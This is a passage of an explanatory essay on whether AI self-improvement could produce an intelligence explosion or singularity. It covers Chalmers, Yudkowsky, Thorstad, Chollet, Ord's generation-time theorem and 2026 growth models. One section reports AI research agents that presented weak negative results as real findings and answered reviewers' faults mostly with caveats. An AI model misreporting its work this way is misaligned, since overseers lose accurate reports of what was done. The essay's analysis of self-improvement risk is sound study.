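AI models do more than retrieve. Astra has repeatedly solved open problems, and there is direct evidence that even a small 2024 model computed intermediate steps. But tests in 2025 suggested that models don't understand everything they can explain. They seem to combine stored answers, stored methods and fresh reasoning in proportions that vary from task to task. If understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, models have some of it, but a high score in one subject is poor evidence of how much they understand in another.

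The evidence for the strongest systems also comes mainly from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and the model can try again after each failure. Success there does not establish that the same systems can predict what will happen when someone changes a cell, an economy or the design of an AI model. Those predictions must be tested against the world, and far fewer such tests have been published for the models of late 2026.

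## Whether a more intelligent system is a better designer

Good's loop works only if each system can design one better than itself. He inferred this ability from the fact that designing machines is an intellectual activity. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned the inference into an explicit assumption, which made it possible to say what must be true for the loop to continue and what evidence would count against it.

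### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
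3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a legal ban, or a machine's lack of interest in building a successor.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, since making the copy more accurate only makes it more like the original. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible,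 because people can nearly always improve a program or a learning procedure.

Language models fit this description so far, since developers have repeatedly improved them with more computation and better training. But a method can be extendible up to the human level and no further. For example, a system that learned only by imitating people might have trouble surpassing the best of them.

For the move from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people design a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10% a round, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 rounds. The thesis only has to hold for as many rounds as it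 takes to reach superintelligence.

### Arguing from two capacities

This version assumes that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, which many psychologists dispute. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without it, using two capacities that he calls G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is something we care about, such as the ability to do science. He needs three assumptions:

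- There is a capacity G of this kind.
- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
- A large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

If all three are true and nothing intervenes, both G and H explode. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some particular kind of reasoning. The link can also be indirect, since an excellent designer with no talent for diplomacy might still be able to build a system that excels at it.

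The restatement answers the objection that "intelligence" has no single meaning, but someone still has to identify a real ability that amplifies itself. Programming is a weaker candidate than it seems, because making a better AI programmer also requires choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results.

### When gains die out and when they grow

Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and its successor scores 110. The table shows how the scores continue if each later gain is 0.9, 1 or 1.1 times the gain before it.

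| Rounds | Each gain 0.9 times the last | Each gain equal to the last | Each gain 1.1 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 165 | 200 | 259 |
| 25 | 193 | 350 | 1,083 |
| 50 | 199 | 600 | 11,739 |
| 100 | Just under 200 | 1,100 | 1,378,061 |

If r is the ratio of each gain to the one before, and r is not exactly 1, the total gain after n rounds is 10 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). With r at 0.9, the total approaches but never reaches 10/0.1 = 100 points. With r at 1.1, every system is 10% better than its designer, as in the example of the proportionality thesis.

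The second gain is 9 points in one case and 11 in the other. With realistic measurement error, nobody could tell from the first few rounds which series they were seeing. Diminishing gains can also add up to a large total. If r were 0.99, the total gain would approach 1,000 points, and the series would level off at 11 times its starting value. In Chalmers's own example of failure, the gains shrink much faster, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and total only about 21%.

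These results depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, the series that grows by 10% a round rises by a constant amount instead. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but those judgements may not be precise enough for us to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

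### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the same problem as one of investment. An AI can use its intellectual work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more such work. The question is how large the return is and whether the AI can keep reinvesting it.

He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a chain reaction leads to an average of k new neutrons, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been about 0.995, and the reaction would have died out.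 If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, rewriting its own software would bring a prompt return, while a gain that needed a new chip factory would arrive years later.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes.

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each improvement costs exponentially more than the last. Suppose that 1,000 units of work return the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908 units. If the AI adds this to the original work and tries again, the return is 6.915, and further rounds barely change it.
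- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI adds to the world economy's growth without transforming it overnight, because any one system contributes only a small part of the progress in computing.
- **Explosion (prompt k well above 1).** An AI improves its own software or gets more hardware within a short time, and uses the gains to find further ones.

Yudkowsky's case for an explosion draws partly on human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in cognition don't seem to have become exponentially harder to make. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also concerns brains at or below our level, whereas the self-improvement loop requires improvements to be easy above it. His stronger point is that an AI could use the gains from science to improve its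 own hardware and code, whereas people have never been able to use them to make their own neurons faster.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given enough evidence for sustained growth. Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability separated them, yet Turing's led to a computer and the average person's to "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both criticisms are fair, and the Turing comparison can't support a claim about dozens of future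 rounds.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. His example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

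That large increase was spread over about 21 doublings in those 43 years. If it was spread evenly, each doubling required about 14% more research effort than the one before. The number of human researchers did not multiply each time chips improved. But suppose AI systems running on those chips had done the research, and each doubling let the same number of chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort would have risen by 100% when only 14% more was needed, so progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

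Thorstad argues that AI researchers can't escape falling research productivity, because the difficulty is in the subject and not in whoever studies it. That is true, but the loop would also change how much research gets done. Falling productivity stops an explosion only if difficulty rises faster than the supply of research. The calculation still overestimates the loop's effect, because it treats twice as much thinking as twice as much research. Chip companies also need factories, materials and test runs, which wouldn't double automatically.

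His evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power depends on how performance is measured. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computation brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other measures. But the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither ratings nor odds directly measure the ability to design a better chess program.

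### Bottlenecks and limits

One part that does not speed up can also hold back a whole process, just as waiting for experiments limits a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks in self-improvement, where better hardware requires mining, construction and electricity as well as ideas. He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips packed too densely overheat.

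Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent looks for ways around bottlenecks, whereas a uranium pile does not push out the rod that is slowing it down. An AI short of chips might write software that needs fewer. This is a good reason not to assume that a current bottleneck will last, but it doesn't show that there will always be a way around it. Chalmers answers the objection about limits by saying that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical maximum. A limit far above human intelligence would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but it would not prevent superintelligence.

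These objections are therefore stronger the more growth the explosion needs. Thorstad argues against the prospect of a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. He is right that even slowly diminishing returns build up over many rounds, which counts against growth on the scale he disputes. His arguments are much weaker against the claim that AI might speed up AI research tenfold before something slows it down.

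### Chollet on intelligence and its situation

François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by the efficiency of learning, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind can solve problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. If intelligence by itself gave people great power, he argued, those with the highest IQs would already be solving the world's major problems. He added that civilisation as a whole builds AI, so a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person couldn't do it alone.

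Yudkowsky answered these points one by one in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that any mind needs some experience of its situation, but denied that it must need a great deal. His example is a rule for predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses, the rule gives a probability of heads of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule contains no information about a particular coin in advance, but its estimate gets close to any coin's bias within a few hundred tosses. Although it depends on the tosses for information, it is much more general than a rule that always predicts 67%.

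He also argued that Chollet's reasoning would rule out things that have already happened. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. The differences among humans are a poor guide to what is possible, since even Einstein's brain was about the same size and speed as everyone else's. A problem that took civilisation centuries to solve also doesn't necessarily need a civilisation to solve it. For example, AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days of playing against itself.

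The example of Go supports Yudkowsky's argument less than he suggests. The program had the complete rules, and each practice game took little computation and ended with a clear result. AI research has no such rules, and a single experiment can occupy thousands of processors. But AI research is closer to Go than medicine or agriculture are, because most of its experiments run on computers.

Yudkowsky accepts that the need to run experiments would hold fast thinkers back. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. If today's researchers instead got processors 1,000 times as fast, he expects progress to be at most five times faster. Nobody has measured these effects, but his guesses show that he and Chollet disagree mainly about how large the bottleneck is.

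In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. This distinction clarifies Chollet's point about civilisation. If designing AI depends mostly on techne, making a system more intelligent might improve its design ability by much less, and the proportionality thesis would fail. But an AI starts with some techne, because it can read the same papers and use the same software as the people who built it, and developers can copy whatever it learns. The argument is stronger for techne that nobody has written down, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which projects will fail.

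### AI agents with unpublished research questions

In 2026 researchers could begin to test whether that sense comes with other abilities. In most tests of automated AI research, the agent repeatedly tries to improve a number, such as the speed of a training run. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without such a target. The researchers took two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, further money for processors, and access to the internet. The papers' own authors graded what it wrote.

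The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of two out of six and one out of six. The agents proposed approaches much like the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had a similar outcome.

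Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, scores this low are hard to attribute to bad luck. Kirgis and colleagues' result may not hold for stronger models released since, including GPT-6 Astra.

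The experiment is most relevant to Chalmers's choice of programming as the self-amplifying capacity. The agents could program well enough to carry out a research project, but they were poor at judging whether it was worth doing. If successive models improved at programming much faster than at judgement, people would still have to choose the experiments, and how quickly they did so would limit the speed of the self-improvement loop.

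Many AI researchers had expected this. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find coming up with ideas harder. Two said more specifically that the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

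Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers see unreleased systems, so they may know something the academics don't. They also work for firms that profit from optimism about AI, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such firms. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, so the share holding each view is a poor guide to opinion in the field, and the reasons participants gave are more useful.

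### How strong the feedback is

Anthropic's figure for August 2026, that Claude led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. If both figures are right, AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead, or something besides AI must be contributing. But METR's estimate is too uncertain to establish a sustained doubling. Even a doubling would not confirm the proportionality thesis, because a single improvement in tools could double the speed of research once and then add nothing more.

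The thesis requires each improvement to bring about the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the feedback loops through which better AI leads to still better AI. It shows that whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

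As an invented example, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output improves AI by 1.2%. Each improvement in AI then leads to another that is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times as large. A 10% improvement leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and the gains die out faster than they did in the table with a ratio of 0.9. If a 1% improvement in AI instead raised research output by 0.9%, the ratio would be 1.08 and the gains would grow.

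Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they appear to be getting stronger. This is the most direct evidence so far on the proportionality thesis, and it counts against the thesis for present systems. It is weaker evidence about later systems, because an elasticity can rise as AI takes over more of the work, or fall if the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

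Their model also separates narrow ability at AI research benchmarks from broad ability at economically valuable tasks, since AI systems might improve at the first without improving at the second. In Chalmers's terms, G would then explode without an increase in H. For example, an AI company's systems might keep getting better at shortening training runs without becoming more useful to a hospital or a law firm.

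A strong feedback loop can still be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research and development system using three quantities: how much a gain in AI ability raises research productivity, how quickly improvement gets harder at the frontier, and how long the gain takes to raise productivity. This delay slows growth, as the late neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. If a better model can't speed up research until new data centres are ready a year later, the feedback may be strong enough to grow but still take years to become obvious.

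## What growth counts as an explosion or a singularity

A feedback loop that speeds up AI progress can produce very different kinds of growth. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Hutter calls that an "intelligence singularity" and uses "intelligence explosion" for rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, which could stop at some finite level.

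### Slower than exponential, exponential and faster

Suppose the number A measures an AI system's ability. Many models of self-improvement assume that the rate of improvement depends on A in this way:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant, and r determines how much a more able system speeds up further progress. (It is an exponent, not a ratio between successive gains.)

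- If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is slower than exponential. With r at 0, A rises in a straight line. With r at 1/2, it eventually rises as the square of time.
- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes equally long.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. This is singular growth.

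In this family of equations, all growth that is faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the family. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A.

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises so slowly that A is finite at every date. The table compares four rules. In each case, A starts at 10, and k is set so that A initially grows at 10% a year.

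| Rate of improvement | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k√A (r = 1/2) | 43 years | 180 years | 6,300 years | Never |
| kA (r = 1) | 23 years | 46 years | 115 years | Never |
| kA log A | 16 years | 25 years | 41 years | Never |
| kA² (r = 2) | 9 years | 9.9 years | 9.9999 years | 10 years |

AI researchers could improve A at a rate proportional to A log A if A is their number and each contributes in proportion to log A, slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord thinks it would be hard to land in this narrow zone, since a little duplicated work among the researchers would slow growth below it.

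### The condition for reaching infinity

For any rule dA/dt = f(A), we can work out when A becomes infinite by adding up the time it takes to climb. At a height A, a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ therefore takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, growth is singular and t* is the date of the singularity. The rate f(A) must also stay above zero, or A would stop growing. For kA², the integral is 1/(kA₀), which is ten years for the table's values of k = 0.01 and A₀ = 10. For kA log A, the total time rises with log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the integral is infinite. A slightly faster rule, A(log A)², does give a singularity.

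Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to reach infinity. A hyperbola can still be a good model if it fits over a large range of A before something intervenes, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but each round of the loop takes time. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, though it seems smooth, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. In AI development, one step may take months or years.

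Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. After any finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, A is still finite. If each round adds A² to A, for example, A grows very fast but remains finite after every round, although in the corresponding continuous equation it reaches infinity in a finite time. To reach infinity by a certain date, a system therefore has to complete infinitely many rounds before that date.

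Ord's theorem states the conditions exactly. Let Tₙ be the duration of round n and ΔAₙ its gain. Growth is singular if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has an infinite sum.

A singularity requires both that the gains add up to infinity and that the generation times add up to a finite total. The gains can shrink and still add up to infinity, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if the generation times shrink in the same way, to half a year, a third of a year and so on, they also add up to infinity, and there is no singularity however large the gains are.

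If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds take only about 101 years in total. If round n also adds 1/n points to A, the system has a singularity at that time but gains fewer than 70 points in the first 50 years. A system whose rounds take 1/n years and double A each time never has a singularity, but its A would be vastly higher after 50 years. So whether growth is singular can be a poor guide to how much happens in a lifetime.

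Generation time also differs from doubling time, the more familiar measure. A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If every round takes a year but the factor by which A grows keeps multiplying, the doubling time falls towards zero, yet A stays finite at every date.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early example in 1985. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

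2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

In Yudkowsky's version, which Hutter quotes, computing speed "doubles every two subjective years of work". Computing speed would be infinite at year 4. The example meets both of Ord's conditions because the generation times add up to four years and the gains have no upper limit.

Now suppose that no round can take less than 0.1 years, or about five weeks, because somebody has to make and install the new chips. The first five doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, so after 3.875 years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth doubling would have taken 0.0625 years, but now takes 0.1, as does every later one. From then on growth is exponential, at ten doublings a year, or 1,024-fold. At year 4, when the computers would have become infinitely fast without the minimum, they are 64 times as fast as at the start. By year 5 they are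 more than 65,000 times as fast, which most people would still call an explosion.

Solomonoff's assumptions are generous, since in practice each doubling of computing speed has needed more research and money than the one before. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the generation times can have a finite sum even without the doublings. The sum is finite if the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, but infinite if they are only n times as fast.

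It seems very likely that generation time has a minimum. Ord notes that some improvement loops take decades, such as replacing the current method of printing chips, while improving how developers train a model takes months. A model can redesign its own harness in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out soon.

He therefore suggests that an explosion might have several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It would become faster than exponential while AI shortened the generation time, then exponential again, but much steeper, once the generation time stopped falling. Finally, it would level off. The economy has gone through something like the first three phases before. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson as saying that it doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years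 after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

### Whether the explosion is one of intelligence

The equations apply to anything that grows, so the kind of explosion depends on what A stands for. Many recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, growth is slower than exponential, because 1 − β is less than 1.

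*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to AI research. In Ord's version, AI can already do research as well as a person, and A is its computational efficiency. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the supply of AI labour is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation raises the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is singular. If β is 0.9 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and progress slows. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, a singularity occurs within six years.

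But doubling A in this model only doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, without making any of them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what could happen, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an AI workforce that both grows and gets better at its work. Even if no individual researcher became more intelligent, a large enough workforce might be a collective superintelligence if its members could be organised well.

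In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If more researchers could always make up for less ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His model separates efficiency (research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can do) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do).

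AI's capability and efficiency each limit what the other can achieve. Using his estimate of how easily one research task can substitute for another, unlimited efficiency would multiply research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%, because the remaining tasks would limit output. Extra capability without extra efficiency is not enough either, because the same AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

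An explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research to produce more than one doubling of both capability and efficiency. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is the main uncertainty. Explosions occur in 0% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly and 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

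Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as self-sustaining acceleration with fixed computing power and human labour. In his model, this always leads to infinity in finite time. But his equations are continuous and have no generation time. If they included one with a floor, as in Solomonoff's example, acceleration would no longer guarantee that result. The 49% is better read as a chance of acceleration than as a chance of a singularity, and it does not allow for shortages of computing power for experiments or training.

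Forethought, a research organisation, uses a looser definition. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI systems design and build more capable ones, and progress accelerates, leading to a rapid increase in capabilities. A Forethought summary adds that capabilities would rise "to well past human performance". This definition concerns what AI can do, not just how much of it there is, but it doesn't require growth to be infinite or to follow any particular curve. The feedback may come from software alone, from software and better chip technology, or from both together with the production of more chips. Each cycle would generally take longer in the loops that involve chips.

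*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, applies the term even to growth without a feedback loop. It measures "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. In its conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers and software does not improve itself, but research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade. This is ordinary exponential growth, and it adds up to a ten-millionfold increase. Good's argument was about machines designing better machines, so this scenario would lack the mechanism he described.

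### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Intelligence has no natural units, unlike efficiency, which doubles when the same money runs twice as many copies of an AI. The same progress in intelligence can therefore follow different curves depending on the scale used to measure it.

Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises linearly also has exponentially rising odds of winning. Ord points out that neither description is obviously the right one.

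Growth that is faster than exponential can also become ordinary exponential growth on another scale. If A follows the A log A rule, its logarithm grows exponentially. But taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each has to grow without limit whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date.

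A change of scale can create a singularity if one of the scales has a maximum. Hutter considers a chess program whose intelligence I is 0 at the start and would be 1 if it played perfectly. If I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, nothing dramatic happens. Measured by 1/(1 − I) instead, the program scores 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99, 1,000 when I is 0.999, and infinity at the end of the year. The program is the same on either scale, and Hutter doubts that a real intelligence explosion has taken place.

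Physicists make a similar distinction. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, its outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre, which no change of coordinates can remove.

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, might produce a false singularity of this kind. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Tadepalli, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months. Suppose that a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, however long the task. Its success rate on one-hour tasks then depends on its time horizon as follows.

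| Time horizon | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.93% |
| Infinite | 100% |

The last row describes a model that never fails at this kind of task. Ord sees nothing impossible in that, and such a model might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Nor would an infinite time horizon require infinitely many generations. Ord's theorem assumes that every generation has a finite score, but on this scale a single release could go from finite to infinite by becoming perfectly reliable. (METR cannot measure this at present, since its longest tasks take a person about 16 hours.)

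Tadepalli uses the time horizon to estimate the share of research tasks that are short enough for AI to do, not to measure intelligence. That share can never exceed 100%. The conversion is sensible, but it assumes that length determines whether AI can do a research task. Some short tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run, may be harder than long ones.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale used to measure ability. A system that is ahead of another stays ahead under any rescaling that preserves order, and generation times don't change because they are measured in months or years. But whether returns are diminishing, or growth is exponential, does depend on the scale. Davidson and colleagues define explosive growth as faster than exponential, which works for efficiency but would be ambiguous for intelligence. Forethought's phrase "well past human performance" is vaguer, but listing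 what a system must be able to do can make it definite.

### Whether a ceiling rules out an explosion

If intelligence has an upper limit, it cannot go to infinity on a scale that reflects that limit, so there is no explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. Universal intelligence, for example, cannot exceed 1. Hutter acknowledges that this seems to make an intelligence explosion impossible, but under his own definition that depends on how close people are to the top of the scale. If we are far below it, machines could still rapidly become far more intelligent than we are. If we are close to it, they would be more intelligent than we are but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that we are close, though he cannot rule it out. He also suggests that a tiny numerical lead near the top might decide a competition, as a fraction of a second can in a race.

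A distant ceiling can have almost no effect until late in the process. One standard equation for growth with a ceiling K is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

If the ceiling K is a million, it reduces the growth rate by only 0.1% when A is 1,000, so someone who had seen only the rise from 1 to 1,000 would have little reason to suspect a limit. The growth rate has halved by the time A reaches 500,000, and growth stops at a million.

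An explosion may run into ceilings much lower than the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the available training data. An explosion might therefore end with a system that was brilliant at some things and mediocre at others for lack of suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities did not, for example if there were a hard ceiling on what the models could do. Efficiency probably has a good deal of room to improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a very rough estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person has used by adulthood.

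### Why measurements cannot settle the matter

Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, but measurements cover only part of it. In Solomonoff's example, the versions with and without a floor are identical for the first five doublings, which take 3.875 years. An observer who timed them perfectly could not tell whether the next would take 0.0625 years or 0.1. An observer could also wrongly rule out a singularity, because steady exponential growth can become singular later if generation times start to shrink fast enough.

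Measurement error makes this worse. Growth is singular if r is 1.001 but slower than exponential if r is 0.999. If A starts at 1 and k is the same in both cases, the rates of improvement differ by only 1.4% when A reaches 1,000. No existing measure of AI ability is nearly precise enough to detect that difference.

Rising growth rates do not prove a singularity either. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord notes that if this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The measure would increase about three trillionfold in two years, but it would be finite at every date.

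Researchers can still measure whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate progress now. Cunningham and colleagues found that it is not yet strong enough, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

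Ord accepts such figures as limited evidence and would also track how the figures change, how short generation times have become and how much further those times could fall. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He does not think progress is safe just because it is not singular. If AI made research ten times as fast but did not keep accelerating it, the curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

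## How the word "singularity" is used and criticised

People who talk about "the singularity" may mean that technology is advancing faster and faster, that minds greater than ours will make the future impossible to foresee, or that machines will repeatedly design better machines. Most don't mean that anything will become infinite. The three claims have different origins, and somebody can accept one and reject the other two.

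### From von Neumann to Chalmers

The historical use of the word goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, his obituary of von Neumann, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and how history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and did not mention machines or intelligence.

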